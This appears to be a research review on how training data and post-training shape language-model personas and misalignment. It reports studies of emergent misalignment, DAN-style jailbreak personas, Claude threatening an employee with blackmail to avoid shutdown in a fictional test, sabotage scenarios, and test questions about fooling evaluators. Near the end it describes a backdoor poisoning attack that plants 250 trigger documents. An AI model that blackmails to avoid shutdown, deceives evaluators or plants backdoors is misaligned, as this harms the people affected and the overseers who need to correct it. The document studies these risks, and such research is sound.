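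Shanahan and colleagues took the terms "simulator" and "simulacra" from janus, but used them mainly to discuss chatbots without treating chatbots as people. They took no position on whether a model represents its characters internally. Andreas did take a position, and researchers can test it by looking inside models.

Shanahan and colleagues also discussed the AI that turns on humans to save itself, a familiar character from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina*. A suitable prompt could lead a model to play this part, and a role-played threat can do real harm if the chatbot has access to email or a bank account. They did not estimate how often this would happen. They limited their account to base models and thought it unclear how far the metaphor applies after reinforcement learning.

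### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, extended the account to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They emphasize the stable default that post-training creates, whereas Shanahan and colleagues had emphasized how easily a conversation can change the character.

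Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like such a character. In the formula, each example is evidence that raises P(z | c) for the personas most likely to have produced it. They think it would be too strong to say that this is all fine-tuning does.

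Some of the evidence from Marks and colleagues is behavior that developers are unlikely to have trained on purpose. One Claude model that was running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this one. The result is good evidence about where the model got the paperclips. But because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, it is a poor guide to how often the model would adopt such a goal unprompted.

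In *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic says it is confident that the account captures something important about current assistants, but less confident that the account is complete or will remain accurate.

### Persona features

If personas are more than a metaphor, researchers should be able to find something like them in a model's activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for them in versions of GPT-4o in which narrow fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment.

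The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, which it had learned from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Give the model 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and record how active each feature is.
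2. Select 1,000 features whose activity increased.
3. Steer the model with each of these features and measure how often its answers become misaligned.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the features with the largest effects.

Wang and colleagues called the feature with the largest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards by giving it a persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity alone separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

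Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. The models' written reasoning sometimes included references to a "bad boy" persona or to DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a well-known trick for getting around ChatGPT's rules.

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can make it misbehave in ways that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. One proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches the model a variety of personas, some of them misaligned. Fine-tuning would then strengthen the personas that give bad advice, because doing so lowers the training loss, and this would make the other behaviors of those personas more likely too.

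The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. The mixture formula is consistent with this gap, since a persona can become several times more probable and still be too rare for a test with a few dozen questions to detect.

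The change was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% in a model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This is easier to explain if a few examples were enough to bring back the earlier persona than if the model had to relearn good behavior.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler way to find traits in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. An automated procedure then compares the model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

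v = mean(h, with the trait) − mean(h, without the trait)

where h stands for the activations. Researchers can steer a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of v, or monitor how far its activations move along v during a conversation or during training.

Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors are involved whether a trait comes from a system prompt, examples in the conversation or training data. This is expected if prompting and training both select among the same personas. Chen and colleagues also broke the "evil" vector down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, all of which respond to pretraining text that illustrates them.

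But a persona vector represents one trait, whereas a persona is supposed to be a whole character. Wang and colleagues' features also each captured only part of a character. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while steering with a satire feature led to factual errors. No single feature matched the pattern of misbehavior in any of the fine-tuned models. There is better evidence that models represent reusable traits than that they represent complete characters.

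### Where the features come from

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models nearly to normal. When the researchers traced the features to a million web documents from a pretraining corpus, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

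These stories depict villains, and many presumably condemn them. The search identifies text associated with the features, but not how much of that text a model needs. Researchers would have to train models with different amounts of it to find out.

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing ordinary models with already misaligned ones, so the features might reflect the misalignment rather than cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by identifying a small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effect with that of random sets of the same size. It treats the directions as a pre-existing cause and argues that they help explain why models become broadly misaligned so easily.

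*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct and consistent. In the formula, such damage would change P(b | c, z), whereas selection changes P(z | c). The paper suggests testing this by adding a second training goal during harmful fine-tuning, to keep the model's questionnaire answers in each persona close to the base model's. If the Assistant still became more harmful, this damage could not be the whole explanation.

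### Tendencies that belong to no persona

The model may also have tendencies that no persona accounts for. A cartoon popular among AI researchers shows a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues take the possibility seriously because reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without characters to imitate. Neural networks that started with random weights and saw no human games have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

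At the other extreme, the model might resemble an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism switches between personas. Suppose a model has learned one persona, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and another, Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead the user even though neither persona is lying, and a search for a deceptive persona would find nothing.

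The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message written by the *user*, who flips a coin to decide between a dice problem, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and a plan to poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The model gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. It showed a similar bias across 50 versions of the test, while the base model's probabilities were close to even.

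The Assistant wasn't speaking in this test, so a model that only simulated characters should not have favored the Assistant's preferred outcome. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have carried over into the other voices the model writes in, or that the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Either explanation would reconcile the result with the persona account, although the account doesn't imply either one.

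Other evidence suggests that post-training leaves much of the simulator intact. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. These few features could still have large effects, especially if they control which persona the model selects.

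### Reinforcement learning beyond the corpus

Post-training now involves far more reinforcement learning than it did when janus and Andreas wrote. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay responding to Anthropic's account, accepts that the account is roughly true for now but argues that it will fail for superintelligent AI. The training corpus contains no real examples of superintelligent AI, so a model that became superintelligent through reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate from the Assistant character it has already learned. It would be trained largely on programming and mathematics problems, which is very different from how people develop their values. The essay concludes that the model's values would probably differ from those people would reach by growing wiser.

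A commenter replied that a model is unlikely to reach some threshold and suddenly start predicting what a superintelligence would do. The commenter expected traits that developers had strengthened throughout post-training to mostly persist. If the model turned against people once it became powerful, it would more likely be because developers had been rewarding the appearance of virtue from the start. This argument makes a sudden change of character less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one.

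Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more opportunities for behavior that belongs to no persona. Reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever its grader scores highly, is an obvious candidate for such behavior. Their impression is that the persona account did not become less useful during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training, but they are not sure this will continue.

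### Testing the persona account

The mixture formula holds for any way of sorting speakers into groups, so it can't be wrong. Critics say the persona account has a related weakness, because its supporters can choose the personas after seeing the result. For instance, most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if fine-tuning on insecure code had left models harmless, a supporter could have said the models had correctly inferred a careless programmer.

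Defenders reply that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since the assistant completes a few lines of code and adds a security flaw each time. They add that if malicious programmers are more likely than others to write such code, training on it should make a malicious persona more probable, even if that persona remains improbable. This reply explains the direction of the change better than its size. Nobody measured the probability of each persona beforehand, which would have been necessary to calculate how many malicious answers to expect.

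A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the 1880s. This fits the persona account, because a person who uses those names is much more likely than most to be writing in the 19th century. If the model had become more modern instead, the result would have been harder to reconcile with that account.

A frequency account could accommodate the bird result too, by saying that the model matched what usually follows old-fashioned text. But conditional frequencies alone don't tell us which contexts a model will treat as similar, and the persona account offers a rule: a model should generalize between contexts that suggest the same kind of speaker. This leads to several predictions that a count of behaviors does not supply:

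- Training on one trait should strengthen others that tend to go with it, even if those others never appear in the new data.
- The same reply should teach a model different things after different prompts. Insecure code that a teacher requested is weak evidence of malice, which would explain why training on it causes less misbehavior elsewhere.
- A description of a character should change behavior without any demonstration. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although it had trained on no examples of Pangolin doing so.

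The account also predicts that a behavior in training text will influence the Assistant more if the speaker resembles the Assistant. Stories about AI are probably not the only relevant text. Marks and colleagues describe a direction in the activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. The toxic persona feature responds to morally questionable characters in general. Deleting every story about an evil AI would therefore still leave many human villains for the model to learn from.

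## Whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave

Writers have imagined machines turning on their makers for more than a century, and AI researchers have written extensively about how a model might deceive its developers or resist shutdown. If a model predicts the Assistant's behavior partly from text about AI, these texts could encourage the behavior they describe. The relevant conditional frequency would be how often AI characters in the training text misbehave.

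### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea is Alexander Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that training a powerful model to predict a blog post saying powerful models will have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt such goals. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

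Some readers objected that a capable model would work out what deception is even if developers deleted every mention of it. Turner replied that this objection is about capability, whereas the worry is about propensity, namely that training on descriptions of AI deceiving people makes a model more inclined to deceive them. Another reader thought that models could understand self-preservation without fiction, so deleting stories about HAL 9000 might achieve little. Turner asked developers to change how they train on writing about the dangers of AI, and did not want people to stop writing about them.

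AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) replies to people who feared that *AI 2027*, the group's scenario about misaligned AI, might help cause misalignment. The group argues that post-training has much more influence than pretraining text. For example, Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, although most people who write online care less about the subject and most fictional robots are interested in other things. The group also expected reinforcement learning to make up a growing share of training, which would reduce the influence of characters from the corpus. If the hypothesis were true, it added, developers could benefit from it by training on a million stories about AI that behaves well.

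A commenter replied that a model might still fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training had not covered. Anthropic later gave much the same explanation for Claude's blackmail.

### Pretraining on different text about AI

Most of the early evidence came from fine-tuning, such as Hu and colleagues' experiment with documents about reward hacking. Fine-tuning puts the new documents at the end of training, where they may have an unusually large effect. A commenter on Turner's essay proposed mixing gloomy text about AI throughout the pretraining data to see whether the effect remained strong.

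Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, describe an experiment of this kind. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by midtraining on another 50 billion. The models differed in what they learned about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary text, including whatever people had written about AI.
- The filtered model trained on the same collection with most of the text about AI removed.
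- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of model-written documents in which an AI system chooses a misaligned action.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI system chooses an aligned action.

To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions inspired by blog posts, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. In one question, adapted from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it loyal to the model's own goals while fooling the evaluators. The misaligned action always has a practical benefit, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and recorded the letter of the answer it chose, using four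 wordings of each prompt and both orders of the answers.

The added documents matched 2,671 of these questions. For each one, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, passages of science fiction and film summaries. The researchers generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from the textbook, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

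| Base model | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect on both sets of questions. An equal share of documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. So text about AI influences a base model's choices, but the amount of text poorly predicts the size of the effect.

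Even the frequency within the new documents doesn't predict the result. In the misaligned documents, the AI system takes the bad option every time, but the model trained on them chose the bad option on the questions only about half the time.

Some of the unfiltered model's 45% score may reflect confusion about the format rather than an inclination to misbehave. A model that ignored the content and always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%, because Tice and colleagues averaged over both answer orders. They found little position bias overall, but the unfiltered model had the most.

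### What the filter removed

The drop from 45% to 31% is less direct evidence that existing writing about AI does harm than it first seems, because the filter removed much more than stories about evil machines. It deleted any page containing terms such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "Skynet", and any page that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers wanted to catch practically every negative portrayal, and accepted that the filter would also remove many harmless pages.

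The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. One of the deleted pages reported on a public discussion in Pittsburgh about the ethics of military AI. Another was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course and ended with a remark about genocidal conflict between humans and another intelligent species.

The filtered model had therefore learned little about AI of any kind. On a personality test, it scored higher than the unfiltered model for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved closer to chance. To measure the effect of negative stories about AI, researchers would have to remove only those stories.

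### Documents that depict both options

Many of the aligned documents also describe the misaligned action. The AI system considers deceiving somebody, the text explains why this would be tempting, and the system decides against it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which describes a later test with the same documents, gives the example of Astra, an AI monitor that checks another system's code and chooses to tell the truth rather than deceive.

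As in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, either kind of document would have raised a keyword count, but the two kinds had very different effects.

Tice and colleagues suspect that the aligned documents worked so well partly because they showed the model the temptation. The filtered model had seen hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whether the AI behaved well or badly. The researchers did not test this suspicion, since they did not try aligned documents that left out the temptation.

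### Post-training and timing

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which closely followed the Olmo 3 recipe but left out reinforcement learning. They trained the models on about two million example conversations and then applied DPO. They also trained models that received the added documents only late, either during midtraining or in a short stage after it. These models used about 500 million tokens of added documents, roughly a tenth as many as the models that received them throughout.

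The table gives the results for the matched questions. For the last column, the researchers began each conversation by telling the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Documents added | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
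| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

After post-training, the model that had received misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered model and even the filtered one. Ranking the three models by how much text about misbehaving AI they had trained on would therefore not have predicted their order of misalignment.

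Tice and colleagues compare this result with the 4chan experiments, in which a model trained on more toxic text was easier to correct. Perhaps the extra documents gave the model a clearer idea of misalignment, which post-training could then suppress more effectively. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody examined the models' activations to check it. For unexplained reasons, misalignment in the model trained on the extra documents also fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same, so something other than post-training may have contributed.

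The reversal disappeared when the misaligned documents came late in training. After post-training, those models were still about ten points worse than the unfiltered one. Misaligned documents made up about 1% of all the training text in the case where the reversal occurred and less than 0.1% when they came late, so the smaller amount did more harm, the opposite of what a reader would predict from frequency alone.

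Aligned documents helped whenever the researchers added them. Post-training made these models somewhat worse when they had no system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in the Olmo 3 recipe, which mostly concern toxic language and dangerous requests from users, and the test questions, which are about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

The researchers also ran their questions on some publicly available models. Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time without a system prompt, about the same as the model that received aligned documents after midtraining. Olmo 3's developers had not added these documents. Olmo 3 differs from the experimental models in many ways, including its reinforcement learning, but its score shows that other kinds of training can produce the same result on this test.

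### How far the pretraining results can be trusted

Each full training run cost about $35,000, and the researchers trained one model for each condition. Their error margins show how much a model's score varied between prompts, not how much it would vary if they retrained the model with a different random seed. Random variation between training runs could explain a gap of six points but is unlikely to explain a gap of 36.

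An earlier public draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported what looked like a clear case of elasticity, the tendency to revert to pretraining behavior, but the pattern disappeared when the team repeated the test with much more data. In the first test, brief further training on 120 million tokens of harmless coding and multiple-choice questions returned some models to the misalignment rates they had before post-training. In a note on the draft, the researchers concede that they had mostly been "reading tea leaves".

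The questions differ greatly from real use, because a model only chooses a letter in a single exchange and never has to carry out a plan or deal with its consequences. The researchers chose simple questions because models of this size can't manage complex tasks with tools. The held-out questions come from a different source, but the same model wrote both sets in the same format, so success on them is only modest evidence of generalization.

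The effect was also narrow in other ways. The models barely differed on standard personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. Training on aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned models on harmful advice.

Stories alone worked much less well than the main set of documents. Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. This was more text than the late versions of the main experiment used. They suggest that most of a novel is about plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not be able to apply a lesson from such a story to a question about evading oversight. They acknowledge that the main documents may have worked best because they resembled the test.

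### A larger model with reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI published a test that addressed several of these limits. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same amount of misaligned documents. A third copy received neither set. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems.

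The researchers left out safety training so it would not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The three models ended up with similar general abilities and could reason before answering each test.

On the original two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents chose the aligned option most often and the one trained on misaligned documents chose it least often, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

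The results were different on the seven chat tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to elicit deception, a blackmail scenario, and questions about removing safety checks to make a system more efficient. The two models scored similarly on five of the seven. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being.

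Both models scored at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent in the model, regardless of how the AI characters in them behaved. If so, the documents' topic would matter more than the behavior they depict. The experiment can't settle this because the baseline model received no additional documents. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the topic rather than the extra training.

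The last set of tests was agentic, meaning that the model used tools and took a series of actions. Some measured whether it would secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. Others gave it impossible programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. On average, neither kind of document made a detectable difference. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on one that involved checking long documents.

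In most of the chat tests, scores improved as reinforcement learning went on, and OpenAI concludes that, outside the original questions, this training had more effect than the documents did. This supports the AI Futures Project's argument about the importance of post-training. But the models had no safety training, and there may have been too little added text, or it may have come too late. OpenAI also did not check whether the documents made the models better at recognizing tests, which could improve their scores without improving their conduct elsewhere.

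A researcher from the original study replied online with a more hopeful reading, stressing that the effect had survived heavy reinforcement learning on the two-option questions, that the chat scores had risen, and that the aligned documents had helped on a few agentic tests close to their subject. The team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, so better documents might do more. But the researcher agreed with OpenAI on the main point. Since both kinds of document usually produced the same improvement, most of the effect probably came from making the concepts more prominent, not from giving the model a particular character. This concedes a lot, because the original explanation was that a model comes to expect an AI to act like the ones in its training text.

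### The cause of Claude's blackmail

Anthropic has claimed that stories about evil AI contributed to Claude's blackmail in a fictional test, which raises the same question about a commercial model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the research the company relied on. In the test, Claude has access to a company's email and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

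The researchers considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models sometimes threatened him:

1. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behavior.
2. The model had generalized badly from other training, such as training to complete difficult tasks.
3. Safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

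They now think the third explanation is largely right. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and none of it closely resembled an AI agent reading somebody's email. On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

In a related test, where the AI could sabotage a rival's cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This fits the persona account if safety training mainly improved one character. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the names did not correspond to a safe character and a dangerous one.

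The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or sabotage. After general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less often than a model that had the same chat training but hadn't started with the stories.

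A larger set of documents worked better, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It combined articles and other texts about the constitution with stories about admirable AI characters. Some of the stories showed the AI setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have had the same effect.

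The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. The researchers gave this training to versions of a smaller Claude model prepared with and without the constitution documents, and the versions with the documents kept their advantage to the end. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's reinforcement learning was aimed at mathematics and coding.

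### Quality against quantity in Anthropic's data

Kutasov and colleagues also compared different example conversations, and their results suggest that counting examples is a poor way to predict behavior. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations (30 million tokens) in which an assistant faces a temptation like those in the tests and doesn't give in. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

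They then generated new responses with an extra instruction encouraging the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation in every example, but it explained why more often. Training on the best version of these responses reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

Another dataset contained conversations in which a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. With only 3 million tokens, it lowered the rate of misbehavior to about 1%, as did the largest set of temptation examples, which was 28 times its size. When the researchers skipped the final step of preparing the data, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19%. The two versions had the same subject and number of conversations, but the revised answers were better reasoned.

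These results concern training on conversations, where examples and behavior should be most closely linked. Even there, the model's behavior depended less on how often it saw the right action than on the reasons given with it.

### Whether science fiction was responsible

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they did not test this. Their experiments show that adding stories about good AI can reduce blackmail. This does not show that stories about bad AI caused the blackmail, because extra training on good behavior could counteract a bad tendency wherever it came from.

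Other possible sources in the corpus include thrillers about human blackmailers, news reports about blackmail and technical papers about AI that resists shutdown. Changing the AI's name doesn't help distinguish between these sources, since any of them might shape how a model continues a story about an unfamiliar AI.

The evidence against the first two explanations is also indirect. In the new experiments, misbehavior declined during reinforcement learning even without constitution documents, and the researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning did not cause the problem. But they selected environments aimed at harmlessness, which were the most likely to reduce misbehavior, and they did not rerun Claude 4's original training with parts removed.

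Public discussion has tended to focus on fiction. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) responds to Anthropic's finding by worrying about the thousands of frightening stories that models have trained on. He may be right to worry, but a direct test would require two models that differ only in whether they trained on those stories. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues is the closest attempt, but its training data also lacked most of the nonfiction about AI.

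### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

The documents in these experiments mostly describe AI systems from the outside. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead put the assistant's voice into the pretraining text. They selected about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, with the selected tokens split evenly between harmful and harmless documents. At a random point in each selected document, they inserted a comment, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read and relates it to a written constitution.

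A special marker came before each comment, and the same marker later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training. The comments added only about 0.55% to the training text. The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters and varied when the comments appeared.

One model received the comments from the beginning of pretraining, and another received them only in the final stage. The researchers trained both models on exactly the same set of tokens, so the comments were equally frequent for each, which makes this an unusually clean test of timing.

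The researchers gave the models the same post-training, then tested them on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model that received the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model that received them late, which did no better than a model with ordinary training.

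The advantage was only about four points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on a fifth as much text. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that small experiments may not show an effect that appears in larger ones. On another test, however, late comments protected the model against attempts to trick it into answering harmful requests at least as well as early ones did.

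The gain on the dilemmas depended heavily on post-training. It required example conversations in which the assistant spoke like the commentator in the pretraining text, and it largely disappeared when the examples gave ordinary answers to the same prompts. Post-training has to identify the Assistant with the character the model learned in pretraining, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding.

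The researchers found some direct evidence of this connection by removing from post-training every conversation that cited certain numbered articles of the constitution. The finished model still cited those articles about 21% as often as it otherwise would have, while a model trained without the comments never did, so the citations must have come from pretraining.

Comments written in the third person did little to help the smaller models follow the constitution, so who is speaking may matter as well as what is said. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, and they measured the models' values by the probabilities the models assigned to fixed answers. It is still unclear whether the early advantage would last through the training of a commercial agent.

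### What could reconcile the results

The experiments contradict each other less if a document's effect depends on how closely it matches the situation and the character in the test. Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems in almost the same dilemmas as their test questions. The documents worked well on those questions in both studies, but OpenAI found that their effect faded in chats and in tasks with tools. The plots of Anthropic's stories did not closely resemble its blackmail test, but the accompanying documents describe Claude by name, and the researchers then trained the model to be Claude. Minder and colleagues linked the text to the assistant most closely, and lost most of the benefit on unseen dilemmas when post-training removed that link.

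Later training can also strengthen or weaken what a model learns from text about AI. Reinforcement learning on coding problems does not particularly reward the values of an AI character in a news article, whereas training on harmless behavior may reinforce them. This would explain why Anthropic's improvement lasted and OpenAI's mostly did not carry over to agentic tasks, but not why OpenAI's misaligned documents often *improved* behavior. That result seems to require some version of the prominence explanation.

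The findings on timing are harder to reconcile. Tice and colleagues got the largest changes in base models from documents added late, while Minder and colleagues got better values only from comments added early. The two studies used different text, tests and post-training. Late training may also be enough to change a model's answers to familiar kinds of questions without changing its approach to unfamiliar ones. OpenAI tried only late documents, so its disappointing agentic results don't rule out a benefit from earlier ones.

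A useful next experiment would vary these factors within a single family of models. It would compare stories about AI in general, documents about the named assistant, first-person comments and unrelated text, with equal amounts of each added early or late in training. Researchers would then put every model through both safety training and reinforcement learning, and test it on agentic tasks that none of the documents describe.

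## When rare or absent data shape behavior

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, a small number of documents about misaligned AI, added late in training, did more lasting harm than ten times as many spread through all of training. Other researchers have found much larger mismatches between the amount of text and its effect. In their experiments, 250 documents gave models a new behavior, 164 example conversations overrode 190 million tokens of earlier training, and models picked up traits that their new training data never mentioned. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency without adding any human writing.

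### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Much of a training corpus comes from web pages that anyone can publish or edit, so an attacker could plant documents to change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. A typical goal is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

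The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models usually train on more text. In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the amount of text used in the main comparison, and trained every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

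The target behavior, writing gibberish after the trigger, was narrow and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it in a base model without further training. They compared the perplexity of text each model wrote with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the percentage had determined the outcome, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

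The percentage of poisoned documents may have mattered so little because the best next-token prediction for a context depends on what follows that context, however rare the context is. Gibberish followed the trigger in every poisoned document, and ordinary text presumably never contained the trigger. Adding clean text therefore made gibberish an even smaller share of the corpus, but gibberish still followed the trigger close to 100% of the time.

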